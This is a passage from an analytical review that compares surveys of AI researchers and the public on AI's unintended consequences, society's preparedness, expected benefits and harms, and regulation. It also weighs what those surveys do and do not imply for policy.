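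The Wisconsin respondents had some familiarity with social questions about AI. Bao asked how often, over the previous three years, they had read about AI's ethics or its implications for society. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), the mean was 3.2 for reading and 2.5 for citing such work in their own writing. Those who read more were slightly less likely to think existing regulations for AI applications were sufficient. The link is weak, but it counts against the idea that researchers are pessimistic about institutions only because they know nothing about them.

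The sample also included social scientists, whose disciplines cover institutions, and Bao found no clear difference between their ratings of AI's risks and those of computer scientists. These social scientists may be unusual in their fields, since they had published on AI. Still, the computer scientists' view does not seem to be a mistake caused by judging matters outside their own field.

The result on preparedness is best treated as the opinion of people who know a lot about the AI that is coming but less about the institutions that will have to respond to it. Evidence from inside those institutions, such as the surveys of American local officials, can help fill that gap.

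### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, called it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that outsiders fear it. MacKenzie, a sociologist, had studied how American engineers and officers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post on his work, reports that the people who produced the knowledge were often unsure of it because they knew how they had arrived at it. People who relied on the results without producing them were more confident, and those who opposed the missiles, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, saw the most uncertainty. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips for the users to form the trough, and rises again for the opponents.

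O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. If AI does follow this pattern, researchers' doubts deserve more weight than the confidence of executives and consultants who sell or buy the systems.

Their data don't establish this. The survey found a wide range of opinions, but people who disagree can each be quite sure of their own view. The split over whether AGI is inevitable, for instance, doesn't show how certain any of the researchers feels. Testing the trough would require asking people how sure they are, and including users who are one step removed from the research. The UCL team did ask how much of each person's job involved AI, which is a rough measure of closeness to the research, but it tested differences in people's worries only by gender, sector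 and three kinds of attitude.

The team's findings about sectors are mixed. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), as we would expect if people who build products see flaws that the advertising leaves out. But they were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which seems to reflect confidence more than doubt.

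The Wisconsin survey provides another rough test of whether people further from a technology are less troubled by its faults. A biologist who uses machine learning as a tool is arguably one step further from it than a computer scientist. Life scientists saw less risk in AI than computer scientists did, but only by 0.16 of a point on a seven-point scale, and they also saw less benefit. This suggests weaker feelings about AI in general rather than greater trust in it.

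The trough itself has also drawn objections. According to the 2007 blog post, the graph mixes distance with politics, since the missiles' critics included politicians and officers with rival weapons to promote. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modelers, found that it was often hard to separate those who produce knowledge from those who use it, and that modelers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. Similarly, the faults in Epic's sepsis tool appeared only in hospitals. So even if researchers are properly modest about AI, surveys of researchers alone will miss some of what users know.

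### Interests on both sides

People who have built a career on AI have reasons to think well of it, and some also have reasons to play up its dangers. A researcher who studies AI's harms is more likely to win grants if the harms are serious. A company may also gain from talk of danger if it makes the product sound powerful. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, knowing how hard the technical problems are could raise AI researchers' estimates of extreme risk, while having chosen to work on AI and believing the problems can be solved could lower them.

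If money strongly influenced researchers' answers, those in companies should answer clearly differently from those in universities, and on some questions they do. Almost none of the UCL respondents in companies named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% in universities and research organizations. Company respondents were also more impatient with public fears. Both differences fit their employers' interests.

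The UCL survey asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on text or images, a question where companies had far more at stake. In industry, 43% said yes, compared with 47% of academics, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI Impacts survey, both groups gave extinction a median probability of 5%. These results make it unlikely that financial interest explains much of what researchers say, though people in industry who answer surveys may be more independent-minded than colleagues who don't.

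### Reading the answers in late 2026

The Wisconsin answers are more than four years old, and the UCL answers more than two. Age matters less for "There will be unintended consequences", because the statement has no deadline and events since 2022 have given people more reason to agree with it. Answers to "We are prepared" describe the spring of 2022, so the 75.9% can serve as a baseline for measuring change but not as a judgment of society today.

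The AI Impacts surveys repeated many questions, so they give some idea of how quickly researchers change their minds. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. The share was 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in October 2023. Between those last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, yet the share hardly changed. Researchers' attitudes to risk seem to take several years to change, longer than their forecasts, which can change in one.

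Those forecasts have also proved too slow. For 33 of 39 tasks, respondents in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of success within ten years. They expected the other six to take longer, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which they placed about twenty years after writing a bestselling novel. By the second half of 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. If researchers misjudged the technology by that much, the views they gave in 2022 or 2024 about its effects on society probably missed a good deal too. The error is no reason to think their concern about preparedness was exaggerated, since institutions have had less time to get ready than the forecasts implied.

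The UCL list of worries will probably become outdated sooner than a finding about researchers' general attitude to risk. It records what worried researchers in the summer of 2024, and the team sorted the answers with that summer's debates in mind. Someone who wrote "fake news" then might now name an AI agent that acts without permission.

The field has changed as well as the technology. A majority of UCL respondents already thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and one respondent's main worry was that the "Leading edge of research is not in universities". O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate research, their preference for secrecy could make it harder to hear from AI researchers. A team that recruited researchers through their publications today could still find thousands of professors, but it would miss many of the people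 who build the most advanced systems, because their employers publish less of their work.

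## How researchers' views compare with the public's

AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does, but the two groups worry about many of the same harms. The closest match to the Wisconsin survey is a poll that researchers at the same university ran two years earlier. In February and March 2020, the polling firm YouGov asked 2,700 American adults to rate nearly the same two statements. Calice and colleagues reported that 69.0% expected AI applications to have unintended consequences and 52.4% did not think society was prepared. Among AI researchers in 2022, the figures were 90.3% and 75.9%, both more than 20 points higher.

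The two surveys differ in several ways, most importantly in how many people gave a neutral answer, so their results don't necessarily show that AI researchers are much more worried about AI than the public is.

### What weakens the comparison

Bao lists the two-year gap between the surveys as one of the comparison's main limitations. During that time, AI advanced, and people argued about using facial recognition to identify protesters and using AI in Russia's war on Ukraine. The public might have given more worried answers in 2022.

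The questionnaires also introduced AI differently. Researchers got no definition, but the public read one that described machines making decisions "without explicit human instructions". Reading that phrase may make it easier to imagine AI doing something unplanned.

The researchers had five answers to choose from, while the public had seven, including "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree". On unintended consequences, 23.4% of the public chose "somewhat agree", and on preparedness, 18.2% chose "somewhat disagree". With only five answers, these people would have had to choose between a firmer answer and the midpoint, and some would surely have chosen the midpoint. The two extra answers therefore probably raised the public's percentages, so they can't explain why those percentages are lower than the researchers'.

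### Leaving out the neutral answers

Among the public, 24.0% chose the midpoint on unintended consequences and 27.4% on preparedness. Some may have held a middle position, but many probably had no view. In the same poll, fewer than 15% felt mostly or very well informed about the science of AI, its uses, its impacts or its regulation.

To compare people who did have a view, we can leave out the midpoint and calculate percentages of those who took a side. Only 7.0% of the public disagreed that there would be unintended consequences, so the share who expected them becomes

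69.0 ÷ (69.0 + 7.0) ≈ 91%

On preparedness, 20.2% agreed that society was prepared, so the share who disagreed becomes

52.4 ÷ (52.4 + 20.2) ≈ 72%

These results are almost the same as the researchers' 90.3% and 75.9%, but the researchers' percentages still count neutral answers in the total. Leaving out any neutral answers would raise the researchers' figures too. The team has not published how many researchers were neutral, but on unintended consequences the adjusted figure would be between 90.3%, if all of the remaining 9.7% disagreed, and 100%, if all of them were neutral. The gap among people who took a side is therefore about nine points at most, compared with 21 when neutral answers are counted.

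The gap on preparedness may well remain when only people with an opinion are counted. The share of these researchers who thought society was unprepared could be anywhere from 75.9% to 100%. If 16% of all the researchers surveyed were neutral and 8% thought society was prepared, which would fit their mean score, the share would be about 90%, or 18 points above the public's. Americans with an opinion expected unintended consequences almost as often as researchers did, but they were probably more likely to think society was prepared.

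### Differences by education

Nobody knows how the neutral people would answer if they learned more about AI, but differences by education offer a clue. Unintended consequences were expected by 57.4% of adults with no more than a high school education, 71.3% of those with some college, and 81.9% of those with a four-year degree. Neutral answers fell from 32.5% in the least educated group to 13.6% among graduates. Excluding neutral answers, 85% of the least educated group and 95% of graduates expected unintended consequences, a much smaller difference.

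Graduates were about as likely as the least educated group to think AI would be mostly or very risky for democratic society (32.8% and 33.1%), but much more likely to support its use (58.0% and 34.7%). They resemble the researchers, who expected unintended consequences more often than the public but also saw more good in the technology. This is further evidence that agreement with the statement reflects knowledge of technology as well as worry.

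Almost all the researchers presumably had degrees, so the fairest public figure to set beside their 90.3% is probably the graduates' 81.9%.

### Similar risks, different benefits

The 2020 poll also asked about the ten outcomes of AI that researchers later rated for likelihood on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings that Bao reports.

| AI will … | Researchers, 2022 | Public, 2020 |
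|---|---|---|
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

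Researchers and the public both average 4.6 across the five risks, but researchers average 4.8 across the five benefits and the public 3.9. The groups differ most on the economy, where the public's average is a little below "somewhat likely".

According to Bao, the public has tended to see more risk and less benefit than scientists do in new technologies such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. AI researchers were also more hopeful than the public about the benefits of AI, but they were at least as worried about the risks.

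The public also divides into different groups. Of the five that Bao and colleagues identified, the largest was negative (33%), followed by an ambivalent group (29%) and a "tepid" group that expected slightly more benefit than risk (24%). Another 8% were ambiguous and 7% indifferent. No group expected high benefits and low risks, a view held by 23% of researchers. Bao suggests that when ordinary people think of AI's benefits, they tend to think of the risks too, whereas supportive researchers may be confident that they can deal with them.

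The 2025 journal article on the same surveys gives different shares but a similar contrast. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarize it, 20.6% of researchers were positive and 9.5% were skeptical, compared with 4.4% and 25.3% of the public. Researchers were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. The public's largest group in the article was the ambiguous one (45.9%), which fits the many neutral answers in the 2020 poll.

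### Researchers and the British public

For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues used questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics poll of the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public expected no positive impact.

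Uncertainty doesn't explain this gap, although it does explain the one on unintended consequences. About 57% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks, and 15% took neither position. Excluding that 15% raises the share who thought the risks were greater from 28% to 33%, which widens the gap.

The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both put false information, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. Their rankings first differed at fourth place, where the public chose worse customer service.

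The comparison is loose because the researchers worked around the world and answered a year after the public did. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere, so location is unlikely to explain much of the gap with the public.

On one policy question, the apparent difference does come from people without an opinion. In another British poll, 37% of the public thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work, compared with 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", while only 5% of researchers did. Among people who gave an opinion, close to half of each group wanted to require explicit permission.

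### Pew's paired survey

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, compares the two groups in the same country at about the same time. Pew, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. Pew weighted the public's answers to represent the US adult population, but could not do the same for the experts because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of that group.

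| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| … about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
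| … about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| … about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts were much more optimistic than the public, and again people without a view don't account for the gap. A third of the public was unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them. Among those who chose one or the other, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit, a gap almost as wide as when unsure respondents are included.

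Some of the gap between experts and the public arises because most of the experts were men. Among experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. If half of the experts had been women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% rather than 56%. That would still be far above the public's 17%. Female experts were also more optimistic than men in the general population, 22% of whom expected a positive impact.

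Pew's experts were less worried than the public about jobs in general, but not about every job. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers over the next 20 years. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. People who followed the progress of self-driving vehicles had good reason to expect job losses in trucking.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI, concludes that experts and the public agree on almost nothing about AI's future except that it will hurt elections and personal relationships. Their hopes do differ widely. For example, 84% of experts and 44% of the public were positive about AI in medical care. But the conclusion leaves out their close agreement about false information, bias and the need for regulation.

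### Agreement on regulation

In Pew's survey, 56% of experts and about six in ten members of the public were more worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) took this view. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

Most of the public and most experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of experts) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (59% and 55%). Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked at companies.

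*What governs attitudes towards AI* is a study of 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. It reports that people's views of AI's benefits affected whether they wanted to see it used, but not how they wanted it governed. This could explain why people who disagree strongly about AI's benefits want the same thing from regulators.

### The public since 2020

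The Wisconsin team's newest poll of the public improves on the wording of the old one by asking about good and bad surprises separately. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in a report with the same title as the 2020 one, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. They found that 69.5% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of the sample must have expected both.

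The 69.5% is almost identical to the share who expected unintended consequences of any kind in 2020. If people had taken the 2020 statement literally, more should have agreed with it than with one about harm alone. They may have read "unintended" as "harmful", or worry may have grown enough in five years to make up the difference.

Worry seems to have grown. The share who thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society rose from 32.8% in 2020 to 48.6% in 2025. The share who thought it would be mostly or very beneficial also rose, from 18.7% to 25.5%. The exact changes are uncertain because the 2020 questions asked about "democratic society" rather than "society", and a different firm ran the later poll. Adults aged 18 to 25 were the most worried in 2025, with 57.4% seeing high risk, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 or over.

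Eom and colleagues report no question on preparedness, so their poll can't show whether the 52.4% from 2020 has changed. That figure predates ChatGPT, when few Americans had reason to ask whether schools or employers were ready for AI. The closest newer evidence is Pew's finding that 62% had little or no confidence in government regulation of AI. That finding covers only government, but it doesn't suggest that the public has become more confident.

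### Who is to blame for unintended consequences

Some of the public hold unintended consequences against AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025. The measures included how credible, prudent and unbiased people thought the scientists were, and whether they corrected their mistakes. AI scientists had the worst ratings overall. The difference came from one part of the prudence measure, the belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences.

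AI researchers also expect such consequences, but it is less clear whether they accept responsibility for them. In the Wisconsin survey, they slightly disagreed on average (2.79 out of 5) that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. In the UCL survey, however, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.

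The two answers are compatible. A researcher could reasonably accept responsibility for a system she chose to help build, such as a chatbot, but not for everything others do with her discovery, such as a mathematical method used in thousands of products. The public may not make this distinction when it judges "AI scientists" as a group.

### The newest comparisons

Two studies from late 2026 compare the public with people who work on AI. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

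The two groups disagreed mostly about what AI will be able to do, and much less in how they reasoned about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Pew found in 2024 that 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Experts expect more capable AI than the public does, so if that led experts in general to expect more job losses, their figure should have been higher than the public's. Opinions may have changed in the two years between the surveys, as AI became far more capable. Anthropic's staff are also unusual, since they chose to work for a company that expects AI to transform the economy, and many of them are not researchers.

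Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found much more pessimism among AI practitioners. They surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, along with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. For the future, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected a negative impact. Among the public, 56% saw no net benefit from AI in any of the areas listed.

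These percentages are much less reliable than Pew's. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people answer one another's surveys. These volunteers may feel unusually strongly about AI. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference between the practitioners' figures for the present and the future could be due to chance. The study is better evidence for the direction of the gap, which matches the findings of Pew and UCL.

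Results on copyright show how much a survey's sample and wording can matter. In one study, 90% of the public opposed training AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent, compared with 64% of practitioners. In the British surveys, the public and researchers were almost equally likely to favor explicit permission, but respondents could also choose a compromise in which creators could opt out.

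Some journalists see a gap in the other direction. *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column on the news site Axios, reported in September that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. This is a reporter's impression, not a survey result, but it is compatible with the surveys. The largest group of Wisconsin's researchers was ambivalent, and people who expect AI to become extremely powerful have reason to expect both great benefits and great dangers.

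### Why the views differ

Differences in knowledge probably explain part of the gap on unintended consequences. In the 2020 Wisconsin poll, respondents took a true-or-false quiz about AI and got about four of nine questions right on average. One item was the false statement that programmers of AI know exactly how their algorithms adapt to new information. About 39% of adults knew it was false, 36% thought it was true, and the rest didn't know. Someone who believes that programmers know exactly how their systems adapt has less reason to expect surprises.

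But knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it. In the same poll, people with high scores on the quiz were more likely than those with low scores to think AI would be mostly or very risky for democratic society (36.0% against 29.7%). They were also somewhat more likely to see large benefits (19.6% against 14.4%).

Research on nanotechnology also counts against the idea that the public worries only because it doesn't understand the technology. Bao cites a 2007 study by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues, in which nanotechnology scientists worried more than the public about pollution and long-term health problems, while the public worried more about job losses and an arms race. Each group apparently noticed the dangers it was best placed to see. Pew's results on truck drivers and human connection are similar, in that experts were more alert to what the technology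 could do and the public to what people might lose. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, the public fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can control it.

Political values do not explain the gap in expected benefits well. Researchers are mostly liberal, but the conservatives among them expected more benefit from AI. Among the public in 2020, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect at least some benefit for democratic society (71% versus 61%). Walter and colleagues also found that ideology predicted people's views of AI much less well than their views of climate science.

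Belief in science better fits the difference between researchers and the public. Researchers who considered science the best way to understand the world saw more benefit in AI but no more or less risk, and researchers as a whole differ from the public in the same way. But Bao found that each extra point of belief on a five-point scale went with only 0.27 of a point more perceived benefit. Researchers scored about one point above the public on the four benefits in this analysis, so even if their belief in science were a full point higher, that would account for only about a quarter of the gap.

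Differences in what people stand to gain may explain more. Researchers whose skills are in demand can expect AI to bring them interesting work and good salaries, while cashiers have more reason to expect a machine to replace them. In 2020, 61.5% of adults with incomes over $100,000 supported the use of AI, compared with 38.2% of those earning under $30,000. Some people also already benefit more from AI. Sacher and colleagues asked people who use it at work how much time it saves on tasks that suit it. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said such a task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of other US adults. The staff may exaggerate, but the public may expect less partly because AI has done less for them.

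Loakman and Lin also raise the possibility of a conflict of interest, since many jobs in AI pay very well. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, found some support for this. They compared the views of 330 US adults with interviews given by the 100 people *Time* magazine named the most influential in AI. Among the influential figures, academics and non-billionaires had more in common with the public than the rest did. The public feared losing control of AI, whereas the influential figures stressed regulation. Moreira and colleagues suspect that this emphasis on regulation distracts from plans to make money, but their comparison can't show anyone's motives.

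A financial interest in AI companies can't explain most of the gap, because university researchers are also far more hopeful than the public. It matters more for questions about the companies themselves. In Pew's survey, academics were about as likely as the public to distrust companies, while experts who worked for companies were less likely to.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI doesn't fully explain why the public's views differ from researchers'. In 2020, only 23.2% of the public mostly or very much trusted university scientists to keep society's best interest in mind when developing AI. The share was 17.8% for scientists in industry and 8.5% for Congress. Such distrust gives people good reason to doubt that they will see the promised benefits. But it should also make them expect more harm and be more likely than researchers to call society unprepared. The public rated the risks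 no higher than researchers did in the Wisconsin surveys, and was less likely than researchers to call society unprepared.

The Wisconsin researchers leaned toward disagreeing that scientists know best what is good for the public, averaging 2.5 out of 5 on that statement. In the 2020 poll, 22.3% of the public agreed with it. Of the researchers, 76% thought that citizens should have a say in how the United States regulates AI.

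## What the findings do and do not imply for policy

People who quote the Wisconsin figures usually want governments, companies or researchers to do something about AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most AI researchers expect AI applications to have unintended consequences.
2. Most AI researchers think society is not prepared for AI's effects.
3. AI researchers' judgment on these matters is good evidence.
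4. A society that is not prepared for a technology's effects should act.

If all four are true, society should probably act on AI.

Non-response bias casts doubt on premises 1 and 2, but the argument requires only that most researchers hold each view, and most probably do. Premise 1 is still true, but less useful, because "unintended consequences" is vague. If researchers had small faults or pleasant surprises in mind, their agreement is no reason to act.

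Doubts about whether AI researchers are experts on society weaken premise 3, more for preparedness than for unintended consequences. The age of the survey answers also weakens it.

Premise 4 is a value judgment, so no survey could establish it. Suppose an AI tool for reading medical scans would save 1,000 patients a year but cause 50 other deaths through missed diagnoses, and hospitals would need two years to set up a way to catch its mistakes. One legislator wants to wait, because a hospital should not use a tool whose mistakes it can't catch. Another wants to start now, because waiting would lead to 1,900 more deaths overall. They agree on every fact but disagree about what matters. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't infer what we ought to do from facts alone.

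Asking researchers what ought to happen doesn't fill this gap, because their answers show what researchers think. Those answers would settle the question only if society had agreed to let researchers decide. Most researchers don't seem to want that, since on average they rejected the statement that scientists know best what is good for the public.

Premise 4 also leaves open what "act" means. A government could strengthen its institutions, slow AI down, or do both. Any of these policies could have unintended consequences. For example, a law that requires expensive safety tests might protect patients, but only the largest companies might be able to afford the tests. This risk supports Collingridge's advice to choose policies that people can reverse, but it doesn't justify inaction, because doing nothing also has effects.

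### A larger role for the public

Dietram Scheufele, Dominique Brossard and Todd Newman, who published the figures in The Conversation, used them to argue for wider public participation in decisions about AI. If even AI experts are uneasy, leaving those decisions to a small group of them is risky. Experts can describe what AI might do, but which uses a society should allow depends on values and fairness. Ordinary people may also see problems that technology leaders and politicians miss.

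Their historical example is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists and policymakers discussed the risks of moving genes between organisms. The public had almost no part in it. Scheufele and his co-authors think a broader group would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, which might have made today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease more affordable. One of these treatments went on sale in the United States at $2.2 million per patient.

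The conference shows that experts can overlook questions that matter to patients. It is much less clear that a discussion in 1975 could have lowered the treatment's price almost fifty years later, because that price depends on patents, insurance and manufacturing costs.

The case for public participation depends less on premise 3 than most policy conclusions do, because people could have a right to influence decisions that affect them even if AI researchers were poor judges of institutions. In the Wisconsin team's 2020 poll, 64.6% of American adults thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology.

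But people can easily take part without having any influence. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found that obstacles to participation led to a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs. A company could then point to its consultation as evidence of public consent. This is a good reason not to let companies run the process, but a weaker objection to public participation in lawmaking. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion also had no power to change the law, but it reported to parliament, and a referendum followed in 2018.

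### Present harms, safety research and speed

O'Donovan and colleagues also want more dialogue with the public. They think policymakers and AI researchers should work together on harms that already concern people, rather than speculate about future ones. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms, so a government that started with those would have support from both groups. It could also check whether a new rule worked by counting cases of AI-assisted fraud before and after, which it couldn't do for a risk like human extinction.

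The findings are weakest as a guide to choosing between present and future harms. The number of people who worry most about a harm doesn't show how much another million dollars would reduce it. A danger that is unlikely but irreversible may need work before anyone has evidence of damage. Some measures, such as better tests of what a model will do, help with both kinds of harm.

Many UCL respondents worried about how people use AI. Karanam points out that this concern fits recent calls from technology enthusiasts to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. But a researcher who worries about misuse may also want rules for developers, since they can often make misuse harder.

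More safety research is the policy with the clearest support among researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to give higher priority to safety research, defined as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Showing half of the 2023 respondents an extra example about bias made no difference to the results.

Such research could be useful whether the main danger is bad medical advice or a system that escapes human control. Premise 3 is also strongest here, because AI researchers know which technical problems remain unsolved. However, researchers may be too ready to recommend more research, and respondents were not asked what society should give up in return. Safety research would also do more to prevent unintended consequences than to prepare society for them, since making a chatbot more reliable does little to help a clerk who has lost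 her job to it.

Others conclude that AI should advance quickly, because delay does harm. If AI would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 10,000 more deaths, and nobody will count those deaths as unintended consequences of AI. The Wisconsin researchers have reason to take this argument seriously, since they rated better health the most likely of the ten outcomes they considered. A country that slows down alone may also let less careful competitors take the lead.

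The main objection is that faster progress gives schools, courts and regulators less time to prepare. A society can also still enjoy most benefits if they arrive a few years late, but it may never recover from some harms. Patients who die in the meantime would miss those benefits, however, so the choice again depends on values as well as forecasts.

Researchers are divided about how fast AI should be developed. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew, four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favor. Those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to want fast development. But "as quickly as possible" is an extreme standard, and someone who wanted quick but careful progress would have to reject it.

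In the AI Impacts survey, which offered more choices, researchers split between slower, unchanged and faster progress. Most did not want a drastic change, with 5% choosing "much slower" and 16% "much faster". Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so their answers don't show whether they would want one country or company to slow down alone and risk falling behind its rivals. Researchers seem to have become more cautious since 2023.

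### What researchers themselves favor

The Wisconsin questionnaire had four statements on regulation just before those on preparedness and unintended consequences. The table gives Bao's mean scores out of 5 for the whole sample and for the two groups with the most opposed views of AI.

| Statement | All | Supportive | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks | 2.29 | 2.70 | 1.83 |
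| Regulating AI may significantly slow important progress | 3.22 | 3.35 | 2.95 |
| Existing rules for AI research are sufficient | 2.71 | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Existing rules for AI applications are sufficient | 2.24 | 2.60 | 1.87 |

Even the supportive group leaned against putting speed before protection and against the view that existing rules for applications were sufficient. Researchers as a whole also leaned slightly toward the view that regulation may slow progress. Many probably think regulation is worth that risk, although the averages can't show how any one person weighed protection against speed.

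Researchers were more satisfied with the rules for research than with those for applications. They may be right, since a system usually does more harm in use than in a laboratory. But most of them worked at universities, so they were also more willing to accept tighter rules on other people's work than on their own.

In response to a later question, 91% of respondents said university scientists should have a say if the United States made new rules for AI research and use, though most respondents were university scientists themselves. Fewer chose regulatory agencies (79%), citizens (76%), industry scientists (75%), Congress (61%), large technology companies (47%) or the White House (43%).

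The question began with "if", so respondents could tick these boxes without wanting any new rules. They also couldn't indicate how much influence each group should have. Someone who ticked both "citizens" and "university scientists" might have wanted citizens to decide, or only to send in comments for scientists to read.

Bao sorted the answers into five groups. The largest, 30% of respondents, would include almost everyone on the list. Another 17% were reluctant to include anybody, though 73% of them made an exception for university scientists. The other three groups favored industry, government, or experts and civic organizations. Researchers who saw more risk in AI were less likely to be in the reluctant group than in the one that would include almost everyone.

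Other answers suggest that researchers' support for public participation has limits. Researchers were close to neutral (2.90) on whether scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation similarly reported that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the technology exists rather than when researchers choose what to work on. Bao wants public input before the research is done, because some choices are hard to undo afterward. The finding that 76% would give citizens a say over regulation is therefore not evidence that researchers want the public to help set their research agenda.

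One reason may be that many researchers think the public misunderstands AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the researchers' own worries are much like the public's.

Respondents to the UCL survey wanted government funding to favor health care and education over military uses. Almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, although the survey didn't define the term. Open models could spread the power of AI beyond a few companies, but they could also help criminals. Malicious use was the respondents' most common worry, and a government couldn't fully address it while also fully satisfying the preference for open source.

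### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers whom they would trust to govern AI. In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organizations to act in the public's best interests if those organizations could strongly shape advanced AI, from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust").

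Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations had the highest averages, above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively high, while Facebook had the lowest score of any American company. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

The American public, surveyed in 2018, had almost the opposite view of two of these institutions, rating the US military 1.56 and the United Nations 1.06. Researchers and the public could therefore agree that AI needs more oversight but disagree about who should provide it.

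These trust scores are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers gave them three years before ChatGPT was released and only months after OpenAI announced that it would stop being a purely non-profit organization. A high score also doesn't show that an organization is able to manage AI. Zhang and colleagues noted that the most trusted organizations had little part in developing or managing it. Such organizations may seem trustworthy partly because they have never had to make a hard decision about AI.

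The low trust in the military fits other answers in the survey. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization decided to work on them. Promising this in a questionnaire is easier than doing it, but researchers can sometimes affect policy without government action. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

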